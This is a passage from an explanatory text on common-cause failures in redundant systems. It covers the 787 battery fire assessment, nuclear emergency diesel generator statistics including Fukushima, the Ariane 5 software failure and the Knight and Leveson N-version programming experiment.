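The rule of three gives the upper limit on a failure rate at 95% confidence. For any confidence level C, the limit after a total of H hours without a failure is

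λ = −ln(1 − C) / H.

GS Yuasa used 60%, which gives 0.92/H instead of 3.0/H.

The limit falls quickly when many cells are running. If 14,000 cells ran continuously for one year, they would accumulate about 123 million cell-hours. With no failures, the 60% limit would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for one cell and 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for a battery of eight. This is only a rough reconstruction, because GS Yuasa also corrected for the difference in cell size, but it shows how a year without failures could produce a figure close to Boeing's.

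The Japan Transport Safety Board objects to the 60% confidence level. It suspects that the figure came from a Japanese standard for electronic parts in continuous production to a nearly identical design, and it would have expected 90% or 95%. Going from 60% to 95% multiplies the upper confidence limit on the failure rate by 3.0/0.92, or about 3.3, regardless of the number of hours. Boeing's estimate would have been 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁷, and the rate in service would still have been about 120 times higher than the new estimate. The original estimate was right at the certification limit, so the new one would have exceeded it.

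Missing failure reports can't explain much either. One unreported failure among the industrial cells would have raised the 60% limit by a factor of 2.2. If those cells had been failing at the rate seen on the 787, GS Yuasa should have heard of about 370 failures over the same period, or more than 40 even at the bottom of the confidence interval.

So most of the gap must come from applying one product's record to another. GS Yuasa argued that a cell's failure rate depended mainly on its manufacturing process and mechanical design. The two cells also differed somewhat in chemistry, but the company said this could change the effect of a failure, not its probability.

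The NTSB accepts the statistical method as normal practice for parts made under controlled processes and used under similar stress, but it found no documented comparison of industrial and aircraft use. An aircraft battery, for example, goes through changes of altitude that an industrial one does not, and it may have to deliver very large currents. When investigators simulated repeated starts of the auxiliary power unit, a joint in one cell reached 157°C. The BEA, France's accident investigator, objected that those tests exceeded the battery's specified power. The heating is also unlikely to explain the failure at Takamatsu, because the main battery's maximum current is about a sixth of that needed to start the auxiliary power unit.

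The Japanese board goes further and calls the calculation "probably inappropriate". Given the result, that judgment seems right. A higher confidence level allows only for chance in the industrial record, and doesn't account for the possibility that the cells and conditions in that record may differ from those on the 787.

### Why the fire estimate left out an internal short circuit

The low venting rate was one error. A separate one concerned what would happen after a cell vented, and this affected the estimate for fire. (It did not affect the count of venting events, since an incident counts once whether one cell vents or eight.)

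Boeing concluded that overcharging was the only known way for a battery to vent with fire. In one test, GS Yuasa overcharged a single cell until it vented, and the flame burned through the battery box. The engineers therefore added protections so that overcharging would require a combination of failures in equipment such as the charger, the monitoring unit and the contactor (a switch that disconnects the battery). Boeing required the probability of overcharging to be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

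Thales did include internal short circuits in its fault tree, but only as a cause of smoke without fire. The tree had no branch for heat spreading from the shorted cell to the others. That branch would have added

rate of internal short circuits × P(fire | short circuit)

to the probability of fire. Suppose that short circuits really had made cells vent only once in ten million hours. To keep this one term below 10⁻⁹, the chance that a short circuit led to fire would have had to be less than 1%. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 300 tests without a fire.

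Boeing relied on one test, which GS Yuasa carried out in November 2006. Engineers drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged preproduction battery to create a short circuit. The cell heated up and vented smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed but did not vent. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa told investigators that there had been other nail tests on complete batteries, but the NTSB had no records of them.

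Boeing also cited the industrial cells' clean record to support its conclusion. That record was irrelevant, because cells that have never failed provide no examples of what happens after a failure. By GS Yuasa's own argument, the difference in chemistry could also have changed the outcome.

The nail test did not reproduce all the conditions of service. Engineers ran it with the battery at 10 to 15°C, roughly the temperature of its equipment bay in flight but well below its maximum operating temperature of 70°C. They did not connect the battery to a charger or fit the ground wire that joins its case to the aircraft's structure. After the two incidents, Japanese and American investigators repeated the test under other conditions.

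| Temperature | Without ground wire | With ground wire |
|---|---|---|
| 30°C | Heat did not spread | Heat spread to other cells |
| 70°C | Heat spread to all cells | Heat spread to other cells |

GS Yuasa had tested the battery cool and without the wire, the only combination in which heat stayed in one cell. Accounts that mention only the missing wire are incomplete, since heat also spread beyond one cell in a hot battery without the wire.

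Each result in the table comes from one battery. The investigators also connected the batteries that had ground wires to a charger, so they changed two things at once. In the tests with the wire, parts of the test equipment ignited the flames. These are therefore tests of whether heat spreads, and they give little idea of how often a fire would follow on an aircraft.

The Japanese investigators convincingly explain the ground wire's effect. The overheated cell swells, melts the insulation around it and touches a metal brace inside the case. With the wire in place, this completes a circuit. In one of their tests, about 1,000 amps flowed through the wire some 30 seconds after the first cell vented. The current produced arcs like those in welding, which heated nearby cells. Without the wire, there was no arcing. The investigators found the same kind of weld between cell and brace in the Takamatsu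 battery.

### Warnings before certification

Batteries had already failed twice during development. In November 2006, the month of the nail test, one caught fire at Securaplane, which was developing the charger. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging of at least one other cell. In July 2009, a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system, most likely because repeated deep discharge and rapid recharging had caused an internal short circuit. Thales and GS Yuasa improved the battery's electrical protection after each failure.

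Ladkin (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, argues that the 2006 and 2009 failures both contradicted the safety assessment and that nobody revisited it as a result. If anything, the dates make this worse, because Boeing's assessment is from September 2009, after the second failure. But the claim is Ladkin's own reading, and it fits the 2006 fire better than the 2009 event. The 2006 fire involved more than one cell, although engineers could attribute it to overcharging, which they already regarded as a cause of fire. In 2009 only one cell vented, as Boeing had assumed. That event cast more doubt on the assumed failure rate, since it showed that a 787 cell could short-circuit and vent after far fewer than ten million hours, although under abnormal charging.

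Ladkin also asks how anyone could miss something as obvious as heat spreading between cells, but according to the NTSB, Boeing recognised the possibility and ruled it out because of the nail test. The assessment did not list this conclusion as an assumption or justify applying it under all operating conditions, so the engineers who reviewed the document for Boeing and the FAA had no written assumption to challenge. Investigators found no discussion of it in the minutes they had of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA. The qualification tests would not have exposed the problem either, because none of them put a cell into thermal runaway.

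The FAA had also given the supplier less attention because the battery was redundant. Its Seattle office did not treat the battery as a critical component, so the agency's automated system for choosing which suppliers to evaluate did not select GS Yuasa. Ladkin would prefer to define a critical component by how bad the consequences of its behaviour could be. That definition suits this case because backup power sources sit under an AND gate when the top event is loss of power, but under an OR gate when it is fire. One burning battery is enough to cause a fire, so carrying two roughly doubles the risk.

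### A dormant defect and a cascade failure

A metal particle or a wrinkle in the wound layers of a battery cell can lie dormant from the day of manufacture. This is a hidden defect but not yet a failure, because the cell still works. The cell fails when it short-circuits, and smoke soon makes the failure obvious. When the first cell then overheats the next, the result is a cascade failure.

If the Boston battery had a manufacturing defect, the defect had been present for about six months, since GS Yuasa made all eight cells in July 2012. The aircraft had flown only 169 hours since delivery, with no sign of trouble from the battery. The factory scanned finished cells, but the images were too coarse to show individual layers, and the company rejected fewer than 1% of cells. The exposure time of a flawed cell that passed this inspection could last until the cell failed or left service.

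All eight cells in the Boston battery came from the same production lot and might have shared a defect, which could have led to a common-cause failure. However, the pattern of damage indicates that one cell failed first and heated the rest. Better factory inspection would reduce the number of short circuits, and insulation between cells would limit the damage once a cell overheats, but neither measure would do both.

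A venting cell can also disconnect the battery from the aircraft. In tests, the contactor often opened within seconds of a cell venting. The main battery is the primary backup if several other power sources fail, so the Japan Transport Safety Board asked the FAA to assess how the disconnection would affect a flight.

Investigators never established what caused the short circuits because heat had destroyed most of the evidence. At Boston, they couldn't determine which of two adjacent cells the failure started in. The NTSB concluded that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process allowed defects that could lead to a short circuit, including wrinkles and debris, but did not claim that one of these had caused the fire. In comments attached to the NTSB's findings, the BEA pointed out that nobody found debris in the Boston battery and that chemical analysis of suspicious deposits in other cells detected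 no lithium metal. It wanted the findings to state that the root cause was unknown.

The Japanese investigators considered lithium deposits, metal contamination and damage to the separator between a cell's electrodes. They report small pieces of metal in two cells, although GS Yuasa believes particles got in when the cells were taken apart. They also noticed that all three incidents happened in January. Charging a cold cell can leave metallic lithium on its electrode, so cold weather could be a shared cause that raises the failure rate across the fleet. The statistical evidence for this is weak. If every month were equally likely, three incidents would fall in the same month once in 144 times, and the investigators looked for a pattern only after seeing the dates.

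### The redesign and the recommendation on assumptions

Regulators grounded the fleet after the Takamatsu incident, and the FAA approved a modified battery in April 2013. Nobody knew what had caused the short circuits, so Boeing could not remove the cause. Instead, it lowered the charging voltage, tightened production tests and put more insulation around each cell. It also enclosed the battery in a sealed stainless steel box with a duct that carries smoke and gas out of the aircraft.

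The incident at Narita was the first known trial of this design in service. One cell vented, the other seven held their voltage, and the gas left through the duct. This is encouraging, but like the nail test, a single case can't show that heat will spread only rarely. If cells continued to vent at 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the remaining protections would have to fail in fewer than one in 5,000 ventings to keep the rate of fire below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

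The steel box is itself a safeguard that does nothing until a battery fails. A disc has to burst to open the duct, and a faulty disc could go unnoticed in normal use. The FAA required airlines to add disc replacement to their maintenance programmes, which limits the exposure time.

In recommendation A-14-119, the NTSB asked the FAA to give its certification engineers written guidance and training on safety assessments for new technology. The engineers were to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions, data sources and methods, and that the analysis or the design is suitably conservative. Recommendation A-14-32 called for tests that force one cell into thermal runaway under worst-case conditions, with the battery installed as it is on the aircraft.

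Much of the advice in A-14-119, including the call for extra conservatism, was already in a draft of the FAA guidance that Boeing said it had followed. Applying that advice to the 787 battery could have meant assuming that every internal short circuit would spread and cause a fire. Even with Boeing's own venting rate, the estimated rate of fires would then have been about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, a hundred times the limit. The NTSB believes that reviewers who saw this analysis would probably have demanded more thorough tests or a design that could safely contain the failure of all eight cells.

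## Emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. The pumps that carry this heat away normally run on grid power. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators should start within seconds and power the pumps. Most reactors have at least two generators, and in many designs any one of them is enough.

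Emergency diesel generators stand idle nearly all the time, so a fault that would keep one from starting stays dormant until operators test the generator or the grid fails. The generators at a plant are also often the same model, burn the same fuel and are serviced by the same mechanics, so one cause can disable several of them.

### Two diesels and a monthly test

Suppose each of two diesels develops faults that would stop it from starting at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and operators test both on the same day every month (730 hours). By the λT/2 formula, each diesel has an average unavailability of 3.65 × 10⁻³, or one in 274. If the faults are independent, the figure for the pair is

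(λT)²/3 = (7.3 × 10⁻³)²/3 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁵,

or one in 56,000. A plant that lost the grid once every ten years would then find both diesels dead about once in 560,000 years.

No plant could confirm the estimated probability of a double failure from its own experience. By the rule of three, it would need about 170,000 emergency starts without one. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the generators fail independently. Nuclear analysts have spent fifty years looking for a better assumption.

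### The Reactor Safety Study and its geometric mean

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its analysts knew that redundant equipment could fail together but had very little data on how often this happened.

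For some pairs of failures, they calculated two limits. The lower limit assumed independence, which gives P(A) × P(B). The upper limit assumed complete dependence, which gives the smaller of P(A) and P(B). They then took the geometric mean:

P(A and B) ≈ √(lower limit × upper limit).

For the two diesels above, the limits are 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.65 × 10⁻³, and their geometric mean is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. This is about twelve times the independent result, so the method at least made some allowance for common-cause failure.

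For two identical components with unavailability Q, the formula gives Q × √Q, which is equivalent to a beta factor of √Q. The beta factor would be 6% for the diesels, 10% for components that fail once in 100 demands, and 1% for components that fail once in 10,000. There was no evidence that the shared proportion of failures follows such a rule. Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation, whom Stott and colleagues quote, called the validity of the study's procedure for common-mode failures "extremely weak".

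In March 1975, between the draft and final versions of the study, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the foam around some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables. Cables for equipment that should have been independent ran close together, so a single fire disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. Operators used other pumps to keep the fuel covered with water.

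### Too high or too low?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In the 1978 *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues said they could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that it had greatly understated their uncertainty. They blamed inadequate data, questionable statistical methods and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures.

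The committee could not tell whether the study overestimated or underestimated the risk. Missing shared causes would make the estimates too low, but the study also contained pessimistic assumptions that would make them too high. Critics of nuclear power sometimes go further than the committee did and cite it as having found that the study underestimated the risk.

According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the committee considered the study's peer review inadequate and its executive summary a poor description of the report. The NRC disavowed the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

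Supporters reply that such studies are useful for ranking a plant's weaknesses even if the total is wrong. The Lewis committee itself wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make more use of fault trees where the data were good enough. In a later review of its own practice, the NRC said that a particular strength of risk assessment was the structure it brings to a problem, although it also valued the method's estimates of absolute significance.

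The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 supports the argument for ranking. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and common disturbances contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, to which regulators had given most of their attention. Three Mile Island began with a routine loss of feedwater and became serious when a valve stuck open and the reactor slowly lost coolant.

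A ranking is reliable only if the errors affect every item about equally. Suppose the plant also has a valve that can cause the same accident by itself, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. If the analyst treats the diesels as independent, the estimate for the pair is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the valve ranks as the bigger risk. With the geometric mean, the estimate for the pair is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the order reverses. Leaving out shared causes lowers the estimate for redundant equipment but not for single components, so it can lead the plant to spend its maintenance budget on the wrong equipment.

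### Alpha factors from event counts

Fleming's beta factor, from the same year as WASH-1400, replaced the geometric mean with a proportion that analysts could estimate from failure records. But it still treated every shared cause as disabling the whole group.

Stott and colleagues trace the next step to Mosleh and others, who introduced alpha factors in 1985. An alpha factor is the proportion of failure events in a group that disable a given number of its components. If n₁ events disabled one component, n₂ disabled two, and so on up to the group's size m, then

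α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m).

This approach is more practical because analysts don't need to know how many times the equipment started successfully. Stott and colleagues point out that the database does not record this number, so anyone who needs it has to estimate it from plant records.

Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, give the counts for US emergency diesels from 2006 to 2020. For failures to start, they list 153.4 independent failures and one common-cause event that disabled a pair. (The decimal arises because some reports are ambiguous and count as a fraction of a failure.) For a pair of diesels,

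α₂ = 1 / (153.4 + 1) = 0.0065, or 0.65%.

One more step turns this into a beta factor. An alpha factor counts events, but a shared event produces two failed diesels. The 154.4 events therefore produced 155.4 diesel failures, of which two, or 1.3%, were shared. In general, for a pair,

β = 2α₂ / (α₁ + 2α₂).

With only one shared event, the estimate is fragile. Ma and Kvarfordt therefore combine the counts with a starting estimate, or prior, based on many kinds of component. It carries the weight of about 0.47 shared events among 22.9 events in all. Adding the two sets of counts gives

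α₂ = (0.47 + 1) / (22.9 + 154.4) = 0.0083.

The prior uses data from 1997 to 2015, which overlap with the diesel data, but it has too little weight for this to matter much. The new α₂ corresponds to a β of 1.64%. The pair's average unavailability is now

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ + 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 13,000. More than three-quarters of it comes from shared causes, even though they account for fewer than one diesel failure in 60.

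The next table shows how much the result depends on α₂. The low and high values are the ends of the 90% range that Ma and Kvarfordt give.

| Value of α₂ | Unavailability of the pair | Multiple of the independent result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (independent) | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| 0.09% (low) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 |
| 0.65% (counts alone) | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 |
| 0.83% (counts and prior) | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 |
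| 2.16% (high) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.6 |

The high value is seven times the low one. The geometric mean from 1975 would have given 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the high value. It may have been less pessimistic for the diesels of its time, when shared failures were much more common.

Alpha factors also give a more useful answer about a third diesel. When any one of m diesels is enough, the probability that a shared cause has disabled them all is

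mα_m / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m) × Q.

For three diesels, Ma and Kvarfordt give an α₂ of 0.47% and an α₃ of 0.27%. With these values, the formula gives a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ that all three fail from a shared cause, and other combinations of failures add very little. Adding the third diesel reduces the probability of losing all of them by a factor of 2.6. With a fixed beta factor of 1.64%, the shared-cause probability would have stayed at 6.0 × 10⁻⁵.

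### What staggering the tests changes

If operators test one diesel at the start of the month and the other in the middle, each diesel still has one test a month, so its own unavailability is unchanged. But testing either diesel will reveal a fault that has disabled both, and there is now a test every half month. The shared fault therefore lasts a quarter of a month on average instead of half, which halves the shared part of the result from 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵.

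Staggering the tests cuts the independent part by three-eighths, as it did for the two batteries. The total drops by nearly half, from 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, with no extra tests. Giving the two tests to different people also helps, as it does in aircraft maintenance.

This calculation ignores repair time. While mechanics repair the first diesel, the plant depends on the second, which may have the same fault. In the staggered scheme that Stott and colleagues describe, operators deal with this by testing the remaining components as soon as one fails.

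Staggering the generators' tests does not reveal faults earlier if the strain of starting causes the failure, because there is no dormant fault to find. Each start carries the same risk whatever the schedule.

NRC guidance gives separate formulas for staggered and same-day tests. For a pair of generators, the part of the failure probability due to shared causes is α₂Q with staggered tests and about 2α₂Q with same-day tests. Stott and colleagues found that NASA analysts chose between the formulas according to how they planned to test their hardware. Stott and colleagues object that the difference comes from assumptions about how nuclear plants collected the data, so a design can look safer merely because its analysts chose the staggered formula. They recommend using the same-day formula in every case.

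They are right about failures caused by the start itself, but for dormant faults the halving is real, as the exposure times above show. Analysts should at least avoid mixing the two conventions. Ma and Kvarfordt list a beta factor of 0.83% for a pair of diesels, the same as α₂, which is the staggered convention. Putting that number into the same-day formula gives only half the shared risk.

### How the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory count shared failures

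Idaho National Laboratory maintains the NRC's database of common-cause failures. *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 2007) describes how the laboratory's staff search two collections of equipment failure reports and the event reports that plants send to the NRC, then classify what they find.

To count as a common-cause event, a case must meet four conditions, which Ma and Kvarfordt set out:

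- At least two components in the same system at the same plant failed or deteriorated.
- They did so close enough together to put the system's task in doubt.
- A single shared cause was responsible, and something linked the components to it.
- The failures did not result from a failure of equipment outside the components' defined boundary.

The last condition avoids counting a failure twice. If a cooling pump serves both diesels, the analyst should include the pump in the fault tree as a separate event, like the fan in the control computer.

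Many events are ambiguous because the diesels deteriorated without failing, the diesels failed some time apart, or the cause is uncertain from the report. The staff give these events partial weight. They also have to convert events between diesel groups of different sizes. For example, if a shared cause disables two diesels out of four, only one of the six possible pairs contains both failed diesels, so the event counts as one-sixth of a double failure for a plant with two diesels.

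This conversion has a large effect on the figures for diesels that start but then fail.

| Failure | Independent failures, scaled to a pair | Shared events | Equivalent double failures | α₂ from counts | α₂ with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To start | 153.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.65% | 0.83% |
| To take the load and run | 90.8 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.18% | 0.56% |
| To keep running | 109.0 | 3 | 1.38 | 1.2% | 1.4% |

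A complete fault tree includes all three kinds of failure. The example above covers only starting, so it understates the chance that a plant ends up without power. A monthly test may also provide little evidence about the last row if operators stop the engine after an hour or two and a real emergency lasts for days.

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that a plant's poor practice contributed to a failure, it adjusts the probability of common-cause failure for the other components in the group. In the two-diesel example, the chance that a diesel is dead at a random moment is 0.37%. If the other diesel has just failed to start, that chance is about 2.1%, nearly six times as high.

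### Fewer events and several sets of estimates

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe the difficulties in keeping these estimates current. One of the biggest is that far fewer common-cause failures are now recorded. Across all component types, the database has 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, a fall from 33 a year to about three. Complete failures of a whole group fell from five a year to one every two years. The number of US reactors fell by only about a tenth over the same period, so closures explain very little of the decline.

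This is good news for the plants, but it leaves analysts with fewer failures to count. The next update will use data from 2011 to 2025, so the one shared failure to start will drop out if it happened before 2011. If the number of independent failures and the prior stayed the same, α₂ would fall from 0.83% to 0.27%. The estimated risk would drop by more than half without any change in the diesels. Ma and colleagues suggest that the field may need a new method.

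They also report that alpha factors differ greatly between kinds of component. A prior based on generators alone is 40% to 70% lower than the general one, while the prior for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, is two to three times higher. With the more specific priors, the final estimates for pumps, generators and a miscellaneous group fall by 10% to 70%. That would put α₂ for starting a diesel between 0.25% and 0.75%. The NRC and the laboratory intend to use these priors in the next update.

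Another version divides the events by cause. Industry representatives had argued that the NRC, when assessing a particular incident, should leave out causes that played no part in it. If a mechanic's mistake disabled one diesel, for example, they considered the risk of a design fault irrelevant to whether the other would have worked. The estimates do vary widely by cause. For pumps that fail to start, the overall α₂ is 1.07%, but for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures it is 3.47%. However, dividing a small number of events into five groups leaves very few in each, so analysts have to pool unlike components. Ma and colleagues prefer the estimates by component type.

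The boundaries of a group raise a further question. Some plants can connect a diesel at one reactor to another reactor on the same site, but the database collects events one reactor at a time. Analysts worry that applying its alpha factors across reactors would overstate the risk, because diesels at different reactors probably have less in common. The laboratory plans a limited study of shared failures across whole sites. (It is also studying digital control systems, where a shared software fault raises different problems.)

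### Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors and 13 emergency diesel generators, two for each of Units 1 to 5 and three for Unit 6. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the grid. One generator at Unit 4 was out of service for maintenance, and the other 12 started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site, and the plant lost the use of 11 of those 12.

Most of the diesels were in the basements of the turbine buildings, and ten of the 13 relied on seawater pumps near the shore for cooling. The flood disabled the engines, their pumps or their electrical equipment. Two of the remaining three were air-cooled and stayed dry in a separate building, but they couldn't deliver power because water had reached the switchgear in the basement below. Only an air-cooled diesel at Unit 6 still supplied power, which operators used to cool Units 5 and 6. Fuel melted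 in Units 1, 2 and 3.

The air-cooled diesels provided partial diversity. They did not need the seawater pumps, so losing the pumps could not stop them, but two of them were in the same vulnerable location as their switchgear.

The NRC's tables include alpha factors for large groups. For eight diesels that are already running, about one failure event in 7,600 would disable all eight. No US plant in the data lost eight diesels at once, so the figure comes from the prior and from smaller events, which the analysts converted to a group of eight. Ma and Kvarfordt say they extended the tables to this size mostly for convenience.

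A more basic problem is that analysts calculate the risk of losing every diesel by multiplying an alpha factor by the rate of ordinary diesel failures. If better maintenance halves that rate, the calculated risk also roughly halves, even though maintenance does not make tsunamis less frequent. The database's criteria would also exclude some of the failures a tsunami causes, since flooded switchgear and seawater pumps may lie outside the diesels' defined boundary.

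Suppose a tsunami high enough to disable all the diesels strikes a site once in 1,000 years. If the plant also loses the grid once every ten years for other reasons, its two diesels would both fail to start about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. The tsunami would disable them 10⁻³ times a year, 130 times as often. To include it, an analyst must add the flood to the fault tree as a shared event, along with the loss of the grid if the same earthquake causes both. The tsunami's frequency has to be estimated from geology and historical records, because diesel tests don't measure it.

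Before the accident, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had carried out probabilistic risk assessments. They covered accidents that begin with equipment failures and other disturbances inside the plant, but not tsunamis. The International Atomic Energy Agency found in its 2015 report on the accident that the assessments also left out internal flooding. A study of internal flooding could have revealed how much essential equipment stood in basements that water could reach, though it would not have estimated how often tsunamis occur. The company had already had one such flood in 1991, when seawater from a leaking pipe entered a diesel room at Unit 1.

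The company had partly foreseen the omitted hazard. The plant's tsunami assessment allowed for a wave of about 6 metres. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres, well above the 10-metre ground level around Units 1 to 4. Managers asked for further study and had built no new defences by 2011.

In 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to keep portable equipment for cooling reactors after an external event cuts off all normal and emergency AC power, and to protect that equipment from such events. Plants can do this without estimating the frequency of every possible flood or fire. But the portable generators and pumps are also standby equipment, so they can develop dormant faults between tests.

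## Backup computers that share a software error

Two computers running the same program share every error in it, so an input that makes one fail will usually make the other fail too. This happened on the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket swung off course, broke up and exploded.

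According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket's two inertial reference units had identical hardware and software. One was active while the other ran as a standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if the active unit failed. In a fault tree, the two units would sit under an AND gate, and an analyst who assumed independence would multiply their failure probabilities. The board gives no calculated probability that both units would fail.

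### A number too large for both units

Both units ran a routine that aligned them on the launch pad. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had designed it this way for Ariane 4 so that launch teams could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. The teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The board presumes that the engineers kept it because they did not want to change software that worked.

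One variable in the routine depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this variable from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large to convert. The standby unit detected the error and shut itself down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer. The main computer treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

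Neither unit had a hardware fault. Their specification required the processor to shut down after any software exception, on the assumption that the exception came from a random hardware fault and the other unit would still be working. That response is sensible for a hardware fault, but both units ran the same program, so a failed calculation in a useless routine shut them both down and the rocket was lost. In the beta-factor model, β for this error was 1, and a third identical unit would also have shut down.

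The error was a dormant defect that had flown on Ariane 4 without causing a failure. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those three within range. This was true of the horizontal variable on Ariane 4's trajectory, so the older rocket's clean record gave no evidence about Ariane 5. The record of GS Yuasa's industrial battery cells was weak evidence about the 787 for the same reason.

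The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. In 1992 they also decided not to include the real units in full flight simulations. Investigators later ran the units' software in a simulation using the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

The board recommended switching off the alignment routine at lift-off and running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible. It also wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimate after an error, and asked the project to reconsider which components were critical, taking software failures into account. It did not ask for a second, separately written program, an idea two computer scientists had tested ten years earlier.

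### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. The hope is that different programmers will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the versions fail independently.

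Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each version had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and to report 240 intermediate results. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each was given a different set of tests, so that the testing would not remove a shared mistake from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

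Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives the same figure. Chance would typically move that count by about 11 either way. The observed count differed from it by about 100 times that amount, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

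Their published counts also make it possible to work out how a typical pair or trio would have performed.

| Per million inputs | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more of the 27 versions fail | 127 | 1,255 |
| Three or more of the 27 versions fail | 0.45 | 704 |
| Both versions of an average pair fail | 0.36 | 13 |
| At least two of an average trio fail | 1.1 | 37 |

An average single version failed on 702 inputs. A majority vote among three versions made failures about 19 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have made failures more than 600 times rarer, so an estimate that multiplied their failure probabilities would have overstated the benefit by a factor of 34.

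Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision they can give different answers in borderline cases. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. One of these versions failed 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. A common teacher does not explain the shared faults either, since each one they had analysed involved versions from both universities.

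### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students who wrote the programs had not followed a rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. In the critics' own experiment, six teams had each written the same program in a different language, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

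Knight and Leveson replied that this count did not test independence. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the critics had not published how often their programs failed together. The critics' 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which made the versions more alike. As for quality, the 27 programs had a lower average failure rate than the programs in the earlier experiments for which the critics had published that figure.

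The reply also cites a NASA experiment in which four universities produced 20 versions of a program, using a process close to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics took part. The versions again did not fail independently, although voting among three of them reduced the average failure rate by a factor of 30, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

Knight and Leveson have a much stronger argument than their critics on independence. A stricter process could still reduce shared failures, as the critics claimed, but showing this would take a controlled comparison of two processes, and nobody had run one at the time. Knight and Leveson had also concluded less than their critics supposed. They wrote that N-version programming might still work, possibly with more versions, but that it could be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts.

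Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that an N-version system fails only if a majority of versions give the same wrong answer, because otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson objected that a system that produces no answer has failed too. Each definition is reasonable for some machines. In the Swedish railway system that Knight and Leveson describe, the signals turn red if two programs disagree, and the trains stop safely. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnect after a disagreement, and the pilots can land without them. A rocket 30 seconds into its flight has no such safe state, so producing no answer should count as a failure there.

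### Why some inputs defeat several programmers

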